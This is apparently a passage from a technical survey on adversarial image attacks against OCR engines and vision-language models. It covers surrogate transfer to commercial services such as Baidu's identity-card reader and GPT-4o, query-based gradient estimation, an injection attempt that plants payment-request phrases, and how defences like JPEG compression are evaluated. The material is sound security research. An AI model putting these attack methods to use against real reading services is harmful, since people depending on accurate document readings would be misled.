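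The examples also don't support the paper's description of the outputs as "completely different" from the originals. In the untargeted examples, "logistic" became "ogistIC" and "books" became "OOKS".

### Identity cards, on screen and on paper

The identity-card study by Xu, Feng and colleagues shows more clearly how transfer depends on the budget. They wanted to protect personal data by stopping software from reading photographs of identity cards, so any error counted as a success. They generated artificial Chinese identity cards and trained two CRNN recognisers on the same data but with different convolutional networks, one as the surrogate and the other as a local target. Both read at least 99.8 per cent of the text correctly on clean test images.

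Their strongest attack combined momentum, random resizing and padding, copies at several brightness levels, gradient smoothing, and averaging over nearby images. For the commercial test, they put altered name and number fields back into 100 cards and submitted the cards to Baidu's identity-card service. They used only fields that the surrogate had read correctly before they were altered, and a mask kept the perturbation off the letters.

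| Budget | Local target, momentum only | Local target, combined attack | Baidu, names | Baidu, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 7% | 7% | not tested | not tested |
| 8/255 | 7% | 5% | not tested | not tested |
| 16/255 | 27% | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| 32/255 | 59% | 89% | not tested | not tested |
| 48/255 | 89% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| 64/255 | 92% | 100% | 12% | 9% |
| 80/255 | 99% | 100% | 45% | 44% |
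| 96/255 | not tested | not tested | 84% | 80% |
| 128/255 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 100% |

The attacks probably barely transferred at the two smallest budgets. At 4/255, six of the seven attacks in the comparison had exactly the same success rate and average edit distance, so the target may have misread those images even without an attack. Most of the local rates are multiples of 1/85, which suggests that the test used 85 images, so 7 per cent would be only six images.

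The methods for improving transfer helped at medium budgets. At 32/255, adding random resizing and padding to momentum raised the success rate from 59 to 83 per cent, and combining all the methods raised it to 89 per cent. Smoothing the gradient without random resizing gave only 55 per cent.

Baidu's service was much harder to fool than the local target. At a budget of 48/255, the combined attack succeeded on 98 per cent of images against the local target but on only 1 or 2 per cent against Baidu. Xu, Feng and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training data almost doubled the budget needed. Local tests between models that share training data can therefore greatly overstate transfer to a commercial system. The test doesn't separate the effect of training data from that of architecture.

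The 100 per cent rate also required a perturbation budget of half the full brightness range (128/255), eight times the 16/255 common in attacks on VLMs. The mask leaves the letters readable, but the changed background is obvious. Removing the mask raised the Baidu rates by at most 3 percentage points. Some successes may be failures to detect the text rather than misreadings. In the published example at 128/255, Baidu misread the name but returned nothing for the number, because it hadn't found that field.

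In tests by Xu, Feng and colleagues, attacks at 8/255 succeeded 65 to 75 per cent of the time against a recogniser with an attention decoder. But the recogniser may have read the cards badly even without an attack, so this result may not show strong transfer at small budgets. The paper gives no accuracy for the recogniser on clean cards, and with most of the attacks its outputs needed about 0.77 edits per character, compared with about 0.02 for the local CRNN.

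For the physical test, Xu, Feng and colleagues printed ten cards with perturbations of 128/255 that had already fooled Baidu, and photographed each with a phone at three distances and three light levels. Baidu misread the name and number in all 90 photographs but read the other fields correctly, so the photographs were clear enough. This is good evidence that large perturbations can survive printing and photography, although it comes from only ten cards, all chosen because the attack had worked on them. The researchers credit the random transformations for the result, but they didn't print any cards made without these transformations. They don't name the version of Baidu's service, but they tested it no later than October 2023, when the journal accepted the paper.

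### Changing one answer on a document

*Omni-Attack* (CVPR 2026) tests whether targeted attacks transfer to closed VLMs. Given an image and a question about its text, such as what date a receipt shows, the attack tries to make the model give a specific wrong answer. A language model writes this answer beforehand and must make it plausible.

The attack first finds the text that a VLM needs to answer a question about the image. PaddleOCR draws a box around every piece of text, and the program erases one box at a time and asks the VLM the question again. If the model can no longer answer correctly, the erased box was relevant. The program then enlarges each relevant box on every side by half its shorter side, so a box of 200 by 40 pixels becomes 240 by 80. The perturbation may change only pixels inside the enlarged boxes.

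The surrogates are two CLIP encoders and a similar encoder, SigLIP, all with fairly high input resolutions of 336 to 384 pixels. The attack moves the image's embedding towards descriptions and generated pictures of the wrong answer and away from the correct one. It runs for 1,000 steps, randomly cropping the image, occasionally applying JPEG compression at qualities between 50 and 100, and randomly dropping some of the surrogates' layers and image patches. The final perturbation is a running average over the steps.

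The table shows the success rates at 16/255 on questions from OCRBench-v2, a benchmark of text-reading tasks. The targets were GPT-4o (6 August 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024 version).

| Area that the attack may change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boxes | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| Boxes with a margin of half their shorter side | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Boxes with a margin of twice their shorter side | 36.5% | 17.8% |
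| Whole image | 1.5% | 0% |
| Half-side margin, boxes corrected by hand | 41.0% | 20.3% |

The attack almost stopped working when it could change the whole image. Every perturbation that fits inside the boxes was still allowed, so the optimiser must have found other changes that lowered the surrogates' loss without changing how the targets read the relevant text. *Omni-Attack* gives a similar explanation, that a large region lets the perturbation act on other information in the image.

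Downscaling probably adds to the problem. If a surrogate shrinks a page from 1,500 pixels high to 378, letters 30 pixels high shrink to less than 8, about half the width of an encoder patch. The surrogate's embedding may then contain little information about the exact words, so its gradient would help little in changing them. A low success rate for a whole-image attack is therefore weak evidence that a model reads text robustly.

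Correcting the boxes by hand added only 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude, so the automatic search for boxes wasn't the main obstacle. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had earlier reported a similar effect with objects, in which attacks on a photograph's main object did less damage when the question concerned something else.

A third-party summary of *Omni-Attack* also gives success rates on text questions at 8/255. The rates cover only questions that the target answered correctly on the clean image, so its existing mistakes can't inflate them.

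| Target | Version tested | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | Open weights | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No date given | 22.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 4.3% |

The low rates for Claude models depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.3 to 19.5 per cent.

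On multiple-choice questions about pictures, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time at 8/255, almost three times the rate for text. According to the summary, text is harder because CLIP encoders represent it poorly and high-contrast text leaves fewer pixels that are useful to change. The choice of surrogates mattered more than their number. On the picture questions, six surrogates did no better against GPT-4.1 than three, and with three low-resolution CLIP models, the success rate fell from 71.8 to 56.8 per cent.

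### Many disturbed answers, two exact phrases

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, obtained almost the opposite result. They tried to make open VLMs output chosen phrases, such as a web address or a request for payment details, in response to ordinary questions. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean photograph and one to its altered version. A text comparison found a changed answer in 66.4 per cent of the pairs, and a language model judged the change substantial or complete in 46.6 per cent. Only 50 pairs (0.756 per cent) contained any fragment of the chosen content, and two contained the full phrase, word for word or nearly so.

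The 66.4 per cent figure mainly reflects which models were tested. One of the four, BLIP-2, accounts for 2,205 pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three changed more than 99 per cent of theirs. The figure therefore does not mean that each model had about a two-thirds chance of changing its answer.

Liu and Lao first optimised one unrealistic-looking image to make a group of VLMs output the phrase whatever the question. They then used the encoder and decoder from an earlier method, AnyAttack, to turn that image into faint noise, which they added to ordinary photographs within a perturbation budget of 16/255. The decoder had learned to preserve an image's general content rather than exact words, and Liu and Lao note that it partly erases the details of the phrase.

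| | *Omni-Attack* | *VisInject* |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A plausible wrong answer to one known question | A fixed phrase in reply to many different questions |
| Budget | 16/255 for the comparison of areas | 16/255 |
| Location | Around the text that answers the question | Whole photograph |
| How the attack makes the perturbation | Optimises it for each image | Passes one general image through a fixed decoder |
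| Success | A judge accepts the output as the chosen answer | The phrase appears word for word or nearly so |

Both results can therefore be true. The budget was the same, but the attacks had different aims, which probably explains part of the difference. A wrong date fits more naturally into an answer about a receipt than a web address does into a description of a dog. The few successes in *VisInject* came mostly from screenshots and documents, where a request to describe the image already leads a model to transcribe text.

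The weak decoder probably explains much of the rest. Nie and colleagues tested AnyAttack directly on 24 models. They had the easier aim of making captions resemble those of a chosen scene, but the attack succeeded on average only 2.1 per cent of the time on ten commercial models and 2.7 per cent on the other 14.

Differences in scoring matter less, because even the loosest count in *VisInject*, which accepts fragments, stays below 1 per cent. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the answers, and Liu and Lao checked its judgements against those of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a human labeller. Judging errors are unlikely to hide a success rate near 38 per cent, since a program can easily find exact phrases.

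*VisInject* also isn't a clean test of transfer. The total of 6,615 pairs fits a design in which Liu and Lao tested each group of two, three or four surrogates on its own members, with 15 questions for each of the 49 combinations of phrase and photograph. If so, they had the weights of every model they attacked, and the phrases were lost in the transfer from the general image to the photograph rather than from one model to another.

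### Transfer to models released in 2026

Transfer attacks on newer closed models have mostly aimed to change the whole scene that a model describes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), M-Attack-V2 outperformed an earlier version against Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. In September 2026, Nie and colleagues tested their O-Attack on models released that year. O-Attack aims to make a model give a photograph a caption similar to that of another picture, such as a market scene. A language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as success.

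With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and three CLIP models as surrogates, O-Attack succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6 per cent on Claude 4.6, 80.9 per cent on Gemini 3.1 and 85.7 per cent on Grok 4.3. Halving the budget lowered the average success rate across these four models and two others from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably lower the success rate, which on GPT-5.5 was 64 per cent without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

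Newer models therefore remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on small open encoders. The rates also depend heavily on the attack. With the same surrogates and budget, M-Attack, the method that Zhao and colleagues improved, averaged 36.2 per cent on the ten commercial models, compared with 77.1 per cent for O-Attack. A low rate in an older study may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a robust target.

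Results scored on captions are much weaker evidence about reading. Many different captions can describe a market well enough to pass the threshold, but an attack that targets a specific date must produce that exact date. An attack can also change the scene a model describes without fully changing the text it reports. In one example from *Omni-Attack*, an attack on a picture of a memorial plaque was meant to make the model see a freight car. The model described a freight car with graffiti, but it also reported a panel with text about a church and its history. *Omni-Attack* counts this as a failure because the description still includes the plaque, although earlier studies would have counted it as a success.

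A short search found no published tests of chosen-text transfer on models released in 2026, so the best rates for closed models still come from versions released in 2024 and 2025.

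## Where surrogates fail, and attacks that query the target instead

A perturbation that fools the surrogate can still fail on the target because the target may preprocess the image differently, correct the recognized text afterwards, or respond to pixel changes in ways the surrogate does not reproduce. An attacker who can submit images to the target can skip the surrogate and use the target's outputs to guide the attack. This takes many queries and has had little success so far on whole pages.

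### How a mismatch shows in the results

| Difference | What happens to the perturbation | What the results look like |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing or tiling | The target averages or skips pixels that the surrogate used | Success changes sharply with the size of the submitted image |
| Crop | The letters reach the recogniser shifted or at another scale | The attack works on a fixed crop but not in the full pipeline |
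| Binarisation | Grey changes that don't cross the threshold disappear | The output stays the same at small budgets, then breaks suddenly |
| Compression | Fine patterns fade or disappear | Success falls as compression gets heavier |
| Language model | The target corrects unlikely spellings | Most surviving errors are in names, numbers or real words |
| Page context | Surrounding text changes how the target reads a line | A line is wrong on its own but right on its page |
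| Gradients | Steps that raise the surrogate's loss may lower the target's | The surrogate matches the target on clean images, but its perturbations do little better than random noise |

A target that uses tiling cuts a large page into pieces and reads each at high resolution, so it keeps detail that a surrogate loses if it shrinks the whole page.

Binarisation turns the image black and white before recognition. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* that small grey changes vanish when the program rounds each pixel. With a threshold at level 128 and a perturbation budget of 16 levels, an attack can flip only pixels that start between about 112 and 144. On a clean scan, these are mostly along the edges of letters. A greyscale surrogate also gives gradients for the white margin, where binarisation erases any change of 16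 levels before it reaches the target's recogniser.

Binarisation can also lower accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On the receipts that Randika and colleagues used, a standard method for choosing the threshold lowered EasyOCR's word accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent.

*MissClick* (2026) tested the effect of compression on a related task, attacking models that look at a screenshot and output the coordinates to click. Either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur cut the success rate of its untargeted attack from 75 to below 21 per cent on OS-Atlas, and from 73 to below 17 per cent on UGround. OS-Atlas also made mistakes on about 21 per cent of JPEG-compressed screenshots that had not been attacked, so some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors. The attack was not designed to withstand compression or blur, and *MissClick* does not claim that either would stop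 an attack that was.

A language model in the target can correct the kinds of misspellings that an attack causes in the surrogate, but not changes that leave the text plausible, such as a different invoice number. Success rates measured on a surrogate without a language model may therefore overstate the damage to generative OCR, at least on ordinary prose.

If the target is open source, a researcher can find the cause of a failure by adding the target's steps to the surrogate one at a time and noting where the success rate drops. With a closed service, the signs in the table are only clues, because several differences may contribute to the failure.

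### Matching outputs, opposite slopes

In the earlier sine-wave example, the surrogate's outputs were nearly right but its slopes were often wrong. Gaps in the training data can cause the same problem. Suppose an engine's confidence in the letter E depends on the grey level of one pixel, and the attacker has trained a surrogate on images where this level was 100 or 110.

| Grey level | Engine's confidence | Surrogate's confidence |
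|---|---|---|
| 100 (sampled) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 102 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 105 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 108 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 110 (sampled) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the sampled grey levels, the surrogate's confidence matches the engine's exactly. Just above level 100, the engine's confidence rises by 0.02 per grey level while the surrogate's falls by 0.02. An attacker relying on the surrogate to lower the engine's confidence would brighten the pixel to 105, which lowers the surrogate's confidence to 0.40 but raises the engine's to 0.60.

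More samples between 100 and 110 would reveal the problem, which is why Randika and colleagues trained their surrogate on noisy copies of each image. Another remedy is to train the surrogate on changes in the output as well as the output itself. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind, Learnable Black-Box Attack, which keeps updating the surrogate during the attack. In the example, querying the engine at levels 100 and 102 would give its true slope, (0.54 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.02, and show that the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign.

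### Estimating a gradient from queries

In a query attack, the attacker submits slightly different versions of an image to the target, compares the outputs, and uses the differences to choose the next change. The simplest version estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, using one query with the pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker. A word crop of 100 by 32 pixels therefore needs 6,400 queries for a single gradient.

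The random-direction method changes all the pixels at once. It draws a random pattern u, which has one number per pixel, and queries the target at x + hu and x − hu, where h is a small step size. If the loss L is smooth and g is its gradient, then for small h

L(x + hu) ≈ L(x) + h · (g · u) and L(x − hu) ≈ L(x) − h · (g · u),

where g · u is the sum of the products of matching entries. Subtracting the two and dividing by 2h leaves g · u, the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying this slope by u turns it back into a pattern of pixel changes, and averaging over q random patterns gives the estimate

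ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [L(x + huᵢ) − L(x − huᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ.

The average of (g · u)u is g because the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry j of (g · u)u is the sum of gₖuₖuⱼ over all pixels k. The average of uₖuⱼ is 1 when k and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise, so the average of entry j is gⱼ.

In a two-pixel example, the true gradient is (3, −1). The slope along the pattern (1, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, which contributes (2, 2). The slope along (1, −1) is 3 + 1 = 4, which contributes (4, −4). The average of these contributions is (3, −1), the true gradient. With only the first pattern, the attacker would get the wrong sign for the second pixel.

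### What the estimate costs

Each step takes 2q queries, however large the image is. The accuracy of the estimate does depend on the size of the image, however. A theorem in Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, implies that for an image with D pixel values and random patterns that favour no direction, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

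q / (D + q − 1).

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points in the same direction as the target's gradient, and 0 means that the estimate is useless. In the earlier linear example of transfer, a surrogate whose gradient signs matched the target's at 55 per cent of the pixels had a cosine of 0.1. The table shows how many queries it would take to match that.

| Image | Pixel values | Cosine with 4 patterns (8 queries) | Queries per step for a cosine of 0.1 |
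|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale word crop, 100 × 32 | 3,200 | 0.035 | about 65 |
| Colour page, 1,024 × 1,024 | 3.1 million | 0.001 | about 64,000 |

Even a poor surrogate can therefore give a better direction on a whole page than thousands of queries, and its gradient requires no queries. But its errors are systematic. Recomputing the same gradient reproduces them, and if the gradient is wrong at a pixel in the same way at every step, the errors add up. The errors of the random-direction estimate are random, so they partly cancel out over many patterns and steps.

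Cheng, Dong and colleagues combine the two methods by drawing random patterns that lean towards a surrogate's gradient. They attacked image classifiers that returned a numerical loss. Against ResNet-50, guided and unguided patterns both succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, but successful attacks took an average of 265 queries with guidance and 673 without. With the 50 patterns they used per step and images of roughly 270,000 pixel values, their formula drops the random patterns altogether once the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's reaches about 0.02.

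The surrogate was most useful at the start. As the attack moved the image away from the original, the surrogate's gradient agreed less and less with the target's, so the program relied more on queries. JPEG compression in front of the classifier weakened both methods. With at most 10,000 queries per image, the guided attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and the unguided attack 42 per cent.

Preprocessing also wastes queries, because many different images become identical once the program has resized or rounded them. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this on a classifier that shrank images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side. One way of shrinking them keeps only about one pixel in 21. If an attack spreads its change evenly over every pixel, the L2 norm of its perturbation is then √21, or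 about 4.6, times as large as necessary. Their results closely fit this estimate. For three untargeted query attacks, the average perturbation rose from 3.6–5.7 to 16.5–24.8.

Sitawarin and colleagues then used a few hundred queries to work out which preprocessing the system applied. Attacks that accounted for it did about as well as attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker with a surrogate could use the same few hundred queries to copy the target's resizing, which would remove one of the mismatches in the first table.

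### When the target returns only text

The random-direction estimate needs a loss that changes when the pixels change a little, but a loss computed from a text string often doesn't. If the engine returns the same string for x + hu and x − hu, the difference in loss is zero and both queries are wasted.

Randika and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated gradients from the edit distance between the engine's output and the correct text. The estimated gradient was zero both when the noise was so weak that the output hardly changed and when it was so strong that the engine returned nothing for any of the noisy copies. They found a workable noise level, 5 per cent of the full pixel range, by trial and error.

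An attack is much easier when the target reveals the probabilities it assigns to its readings. Balkanski and colleagues used these probabilities to attack black-and-white images. Their algorithm tries flipping individual pixels, measures how far the probability of the correct text falls, and keeps the most damaging flip. To hide the changes, it considers only pixels on the border between black and white. It saves queries by first trying pixels that had a large effect in the previous round and the neighbours of the last flipped pixel.

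In many cases, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word, so binarisation does not make an engine robust, even though it removes faint perturbations. Balkanski and colleagues also fooled commercial cheque-reading software. This was much harder because the software reads the amount in both digits and words and flags the cheque if the two disagree.

### A pilot attack on DeepSeek-OCR

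In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported a pilot test of the random-direction method on DeepSeek-OCR, using only the text that it returned. Their loss rests on the similarity of two strings a and b,

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|),

where M is the number of characters in matching blocks and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. OPEN and OPFN share three characters, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The untargeted attack tries to lower the similarity between the new output and the original one. The targeted attack tries to raise the similarity between the new output and a chosen text.

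Each step used two queries for each of four random patterns, plus one to check the result. With at most 20 steps and one query for the clean page, the limit was 181 queries per page. The program saved every image as a JPEG before DeepSeek-OCR read it, as a real service might. Sun and colleagues note that rounding and compression can erase the difference between the two queries for a pattern, so the step size h must be large enough to preserve it.

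At a perturbation budget of 8/255, none of the nine completed untargeted pages reached the required similarity of 0.05 or less. This threshold is very strict, since the similarity would still be 0.18 if DeepSeek-OCR dropped 90 per cent of a page and read the rest perfectly. The attack may therefore have damaged the nine pages, even though it didn't destroy nearly all of their text.

The most dramatic failure occurred on a demonstration page outside the formal test. The model repeated itself and printed parts of its own prompt, increasing the output from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Even there, the similarity was 0.057, just above the threshold.

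It isn't clear that the optimisation caused this damage. Sun and colleagues hadn't yet run their planned comparisons with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, or measured how much the output varies when DeepSeek-OCR reads the same clean page ten times. The random-noise comparison matters most because the perturbation may be hardly better than noise after the optimiser's first step. That step moves nearly every pixel by about 7.7 grey levels, almost the whole budget, and on a page-sized image four patterns give very little information about which way to move each pixel.

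Targeted rewriting never worked. In the tests on Chinese pages, the output didn't change. On one demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but didn't contain the chosen phrase.

The loss makes small targeted edits especially hard. Suppose an attacker wants to change four characters on a page of 1,000. The original output has a similarity of 0.996 to the chosen text, so the loss starts at 0.004. Sun and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful if the loss falls to 5 per cent of its starting value, here 0.0002. A single wrong character anywhere on the page adds 0.001 to the loss, so only a perfect output would pass. The loss also gives no extra weight to the four characters the attacker wants to change.

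Sun and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and make no general claim that the attack is effective. A search in October 2026 found no later version with the full results. The pilot shows that an attacker can run the method without gradients or scores, but not that the method finds useful perturbations within 181 queries. It also does not measure how well DeepSeek-OCR would resist an attacker who used its public weights.

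### Errors on lines and on whole pages

*AIRRI* also tests query attacks that use only the returned text. These attacks search for a pattern of pixel changes that alters the text at the smallest possible strength, without estimating a gradient. RayS assigns each pixel a plus or a minus, finds the smallest strength at which the text changes, and then flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels to check whether the new pattern changes the text at a lower strength. ADBA saves queries by comparing two patterns at the same strength and keeping the one that still changes the text. SurFree produced no usable images within its distance limit.

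The attacks changed only selected lines of each document. *AIRRI* reports the character error rate both for crops of those lines and for the whole document with the altered lines back in place. The table gives these rates as percentages for ADBA, the strongest attack, on university assignments.

| Budget | EasyOCR, lines | EasyOCR, page | GOT-OCR2, lines | GOT-OCR2, page | Tesseract, lines | Tesseract, page |
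|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 16/255 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 32/255 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 64/255 | 49.8 | 8.1 | 57.9 | 1.7 | 48.6 | 7.9 |

The attack did little on any engine until the budget reached 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range and easy to see on a white page. It often took thousands of queries. RayS was much weaker. At the same budget, its error rates on the text lines were 11 per cent for EasyOCR and Tesseract and 26 per cent for GOT-OCR2. Part of the gap may arise because RayS stops once it finds a pattern within the budget that changes the text, even by one character.

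GOT-OCR2 has the same error rate on lines, about 20 per cent, at the small budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, so the attack is probably not the cause. *AIRRI* suggests that the model, which reads whole pages, struggles with short crops that have no surrounding text. Without an error rate for clean crops, a reader could easily mistake this weakness for a successful attack.

On whole pages, GOT-OCR2 made almost no errors, and *AIRRI* concludes that the model uses the rest of the document to compensate for the altered lines. The page-level error rates alone don't show this, because most of each page was unaltered. If the altered lines held 5 per cent of the text and half their characters were wrong, the page's error rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points.

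Comparing the increases is a better test. Between 32/255 and 64/255, GOT-OCR2's error rate rose by 36.5 points on the lines and 1.7 points on the page, so the page increase was 4.6 per cent of the line increase. The ratio was 5.6 per cent for EasyOCR and 5.3 per cent for Tesseract. If the altered lines made up a similar share of the text for all three engines, the page context protected GOT-OCR2 only slightly more than the others.

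On school reading passages, by contrast, GOT-OCR2 had an error rate of 53 per cent on the altered lines at 64/255 but 0.0 per cent on the whole pages. Dilution can't explain the difference, because one badly misread line would noticeably raise a page's error rate. On these passages, the surrounding text or the familiar page format seems to have prevented nearly all the errors.

However, the low page figures for GOT-OCR2 are hard to reconcile with *AIRRI*, which tested ordinary image changes and found that the model had an error rate of 31 per cent on clean assignment pages. An attack can't plausibly lower that error rate to zero, so the two tests must have differed in their pages, settings or scoring. The evidence that page context protects GOT-OCR2 is therefore suggestive at best.

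An attack on isolated crops can thus look stronger than it would be in use, because some models read crops badly even without an attack and a full page may help the model recover the text. A low error rate for a whole page can make an attack look weaker than it is, since the average may hide a line in which half the characters are wrong, even if that line contains the total of an invoice. The most informative measurement would compare the error rate on the altered lines before and after the attack, while the engine reads the whole page.

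## What a surrogate attack shows about robustness

A researcher learns much more about the target when an attack computed on a surrogate fools it than when the attack fails, because the two results support different inferences, which need different premises.

### Two inferences

The first inference starts from a success on the surrogate:

1. A perturbation within the budget makes the surrogate misread an image.
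2. The target reacts to that perturbation much as the surrogate does.
3. So the target will misread the image too.

The second premise is the uncertain one. Similar accuracy on clean images doesn't support it, because two systems can read those images equally well and still respond in opposite ways to the same small change. A measured transfer rate for the same two systems at the same budget is better evidence. These rates vary widely. Song and Shmatikov used a surrogate with Tesseract's own weights, and most of their perturbations worked. The identity-card attack by Xu, Feng and colleagues, by contrast, almost always fooled a local target at a budget where it hardly ever fooled Baidu's service. An attacker who can submit the image to the target doesn't need the premise. If the target reads the clean image correctly and misreads the altered one, the attack worked on that image.

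The second inference starts from failure:

1. Perturbations computed on surrogates do not make the target misread.
2. If any perturbation within the budget could fool the target, these attacks would probably have found one.
3. So the target is robust within that budget.

This second premise is much harder to support. Robustness is a claim about every perturbation within the budget, and a failed attack shows only that the perturbations tested did not work. The attack in *Omni-Attack*, for example, rarely worked on GPT-4o until it was confined to the area around the relevant text. A researcher who had run only the first version might have concluded that GPT-4o was robust.

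A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the attack is stronger. If a researcher thinks a target is 90 per cent likely to be vulnerable, and an attack that works on a quarter of vulnerable targets fails, the estimate falls only to 87 per cent. If the attack works on 99 per cent of vulnerable targets, a failure lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. Transfer attacks on closed systems are usually closer to the weaker attack. To conclude that a target is probably robust, a researcher needs attacks that use the target's own weights, or many queries, and that demonstrably work on similar undefended systems.

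### Defences that only block the gradient

Even full access to the weights isn't enough if the attack can't get a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three forms. Steps such as rounding cause shattered gradients, random steps make the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next, and very long computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. In all three cases the harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them with, respectively, a smooth approximation in the backward pass, an average over many random runs, or a change of variables. Query-based attacks can also work because they don't need the gradient.

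One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke put image-processing steps in front of a classifier, including JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels. Its designers had reported that the strongest steps kept accuracy above 60 per cent under attack. For JPEG and colour reduction, Athalye and colleagues used the identity function in the backward pass. Their attacks lowered accuracy to zero against even the strongest step and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' best attack left accuracy at 32.8 per cent, and Athalye and colleagues lowered it to zero by averaging over the random choices.

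A surrogate can help expose such a defence. Thermometer encoding, the threshold-based defence, was combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial images. In the original evaluation, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80 per cent, while images computed on a different model reduced it to 67 per cent. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack was faulty. With a better backward approximation, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30 per cent.

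*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks as a general test. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the defence is probably obstructing gradients. High accuracy under white-box attack but moderate accuracy under black-box attack suggests a mix of obstruction and real robustness.

The comparison can fail to reveal the problem when both attacks are weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports the accuracy of an image classifier behind JPEG compression under different attacks. These are the figures for the mildest attack strength.

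| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Black-box PGD | 65.7% |
| Identity function in the backward pass | 18.7% |
| White-box PGD | 8.7% |
| Trained network in the backward pass | 5.2% |

Someone who tried only the black-box attack would conclude that JPEG compression protects the classifier well. They would conclude the same from a white-box attack that stopped at the rounding step, because it would have no gradient to follow.

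Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses, a larger budget doesn't increase success, or an attack fails even with an unlimited budget. The last sign is easy to check for OCR, because a budget of 128/255 can turn a black-and-white page uniformly grey. If an untargeted attack still fails at that budget, the attack must be at fault. But the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

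### When a step really removes the perturbation

The thresholds and file conversion in OCR software can also make a gradient attack fail, although nobody designed them as defences. Sun and colleagues, whose attacks on DeepSeek-OCR fell short, rightly don't claim that the model is robust. They also note that JPEG compression can push the largest pixel change above the attack's budget, so file conversion doesn't always shrink a perturbation.

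Defenders can reply that some of these steps remove small perturbations whether or not the attacker has a gradient, and sometimes this can be proved. One example is the earlier program that makes every pixel black or white, when the threshold is at level 128 and the perturbation budget is 16 levels.

| Page | Pixels within 16 levels of the threshold | Gradient through the threshold | Black-and-white images the attacker can produce |
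|---|---|---|---|
| Fax with only pure black and pure white | 0 | Zero | 1 |
| Scan with grey edges around the letters | 40 | Zero | About 1.1 trillion |

No attack within the budget can affect how the program reads the fax, because the recogniser always receives the same image. On the scan, the attacker can choose among a trillion versions, and a single flipped pixel can be enough, as Balkanski and colleagues showed. The gradient is zero on both pages, so it can't tell them apart. (The proof for the fax also assumes a fixed threshold. Many programs compute the threshold from the image, and then a perturbation might move it.)

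For steps such as JPEG compression, where counting isn't practical, an experiment can separate the two effects. It measures success rates at the same budget without the step, with the step when the attack ignores it, and with the step when the attack accounts for it. The figures below are invented.

| Without the step | Attack ignores the step | Attack accounts for the step | Likely explanation |
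|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 88% | The step gives almost no protection against an informed attacker |
| 90% | 5% | 6% | The step removes the perturbation, if the informed attack is a strong one |
| 90% | 5% | 35% | The step gives some protection, but less than it first seemed |

The third pattern appears in *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with a patch in the camera image. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2 per cent. When the attacker included the compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 28.7 per cent, still well below the rate without compression. *MissClick* reports that JPEG compression or blur cut the success rate of its targeted attack to below 5 per cent, but it does not report a rate for an attack optimised against either defence, so its result could fit any of the three patterns.

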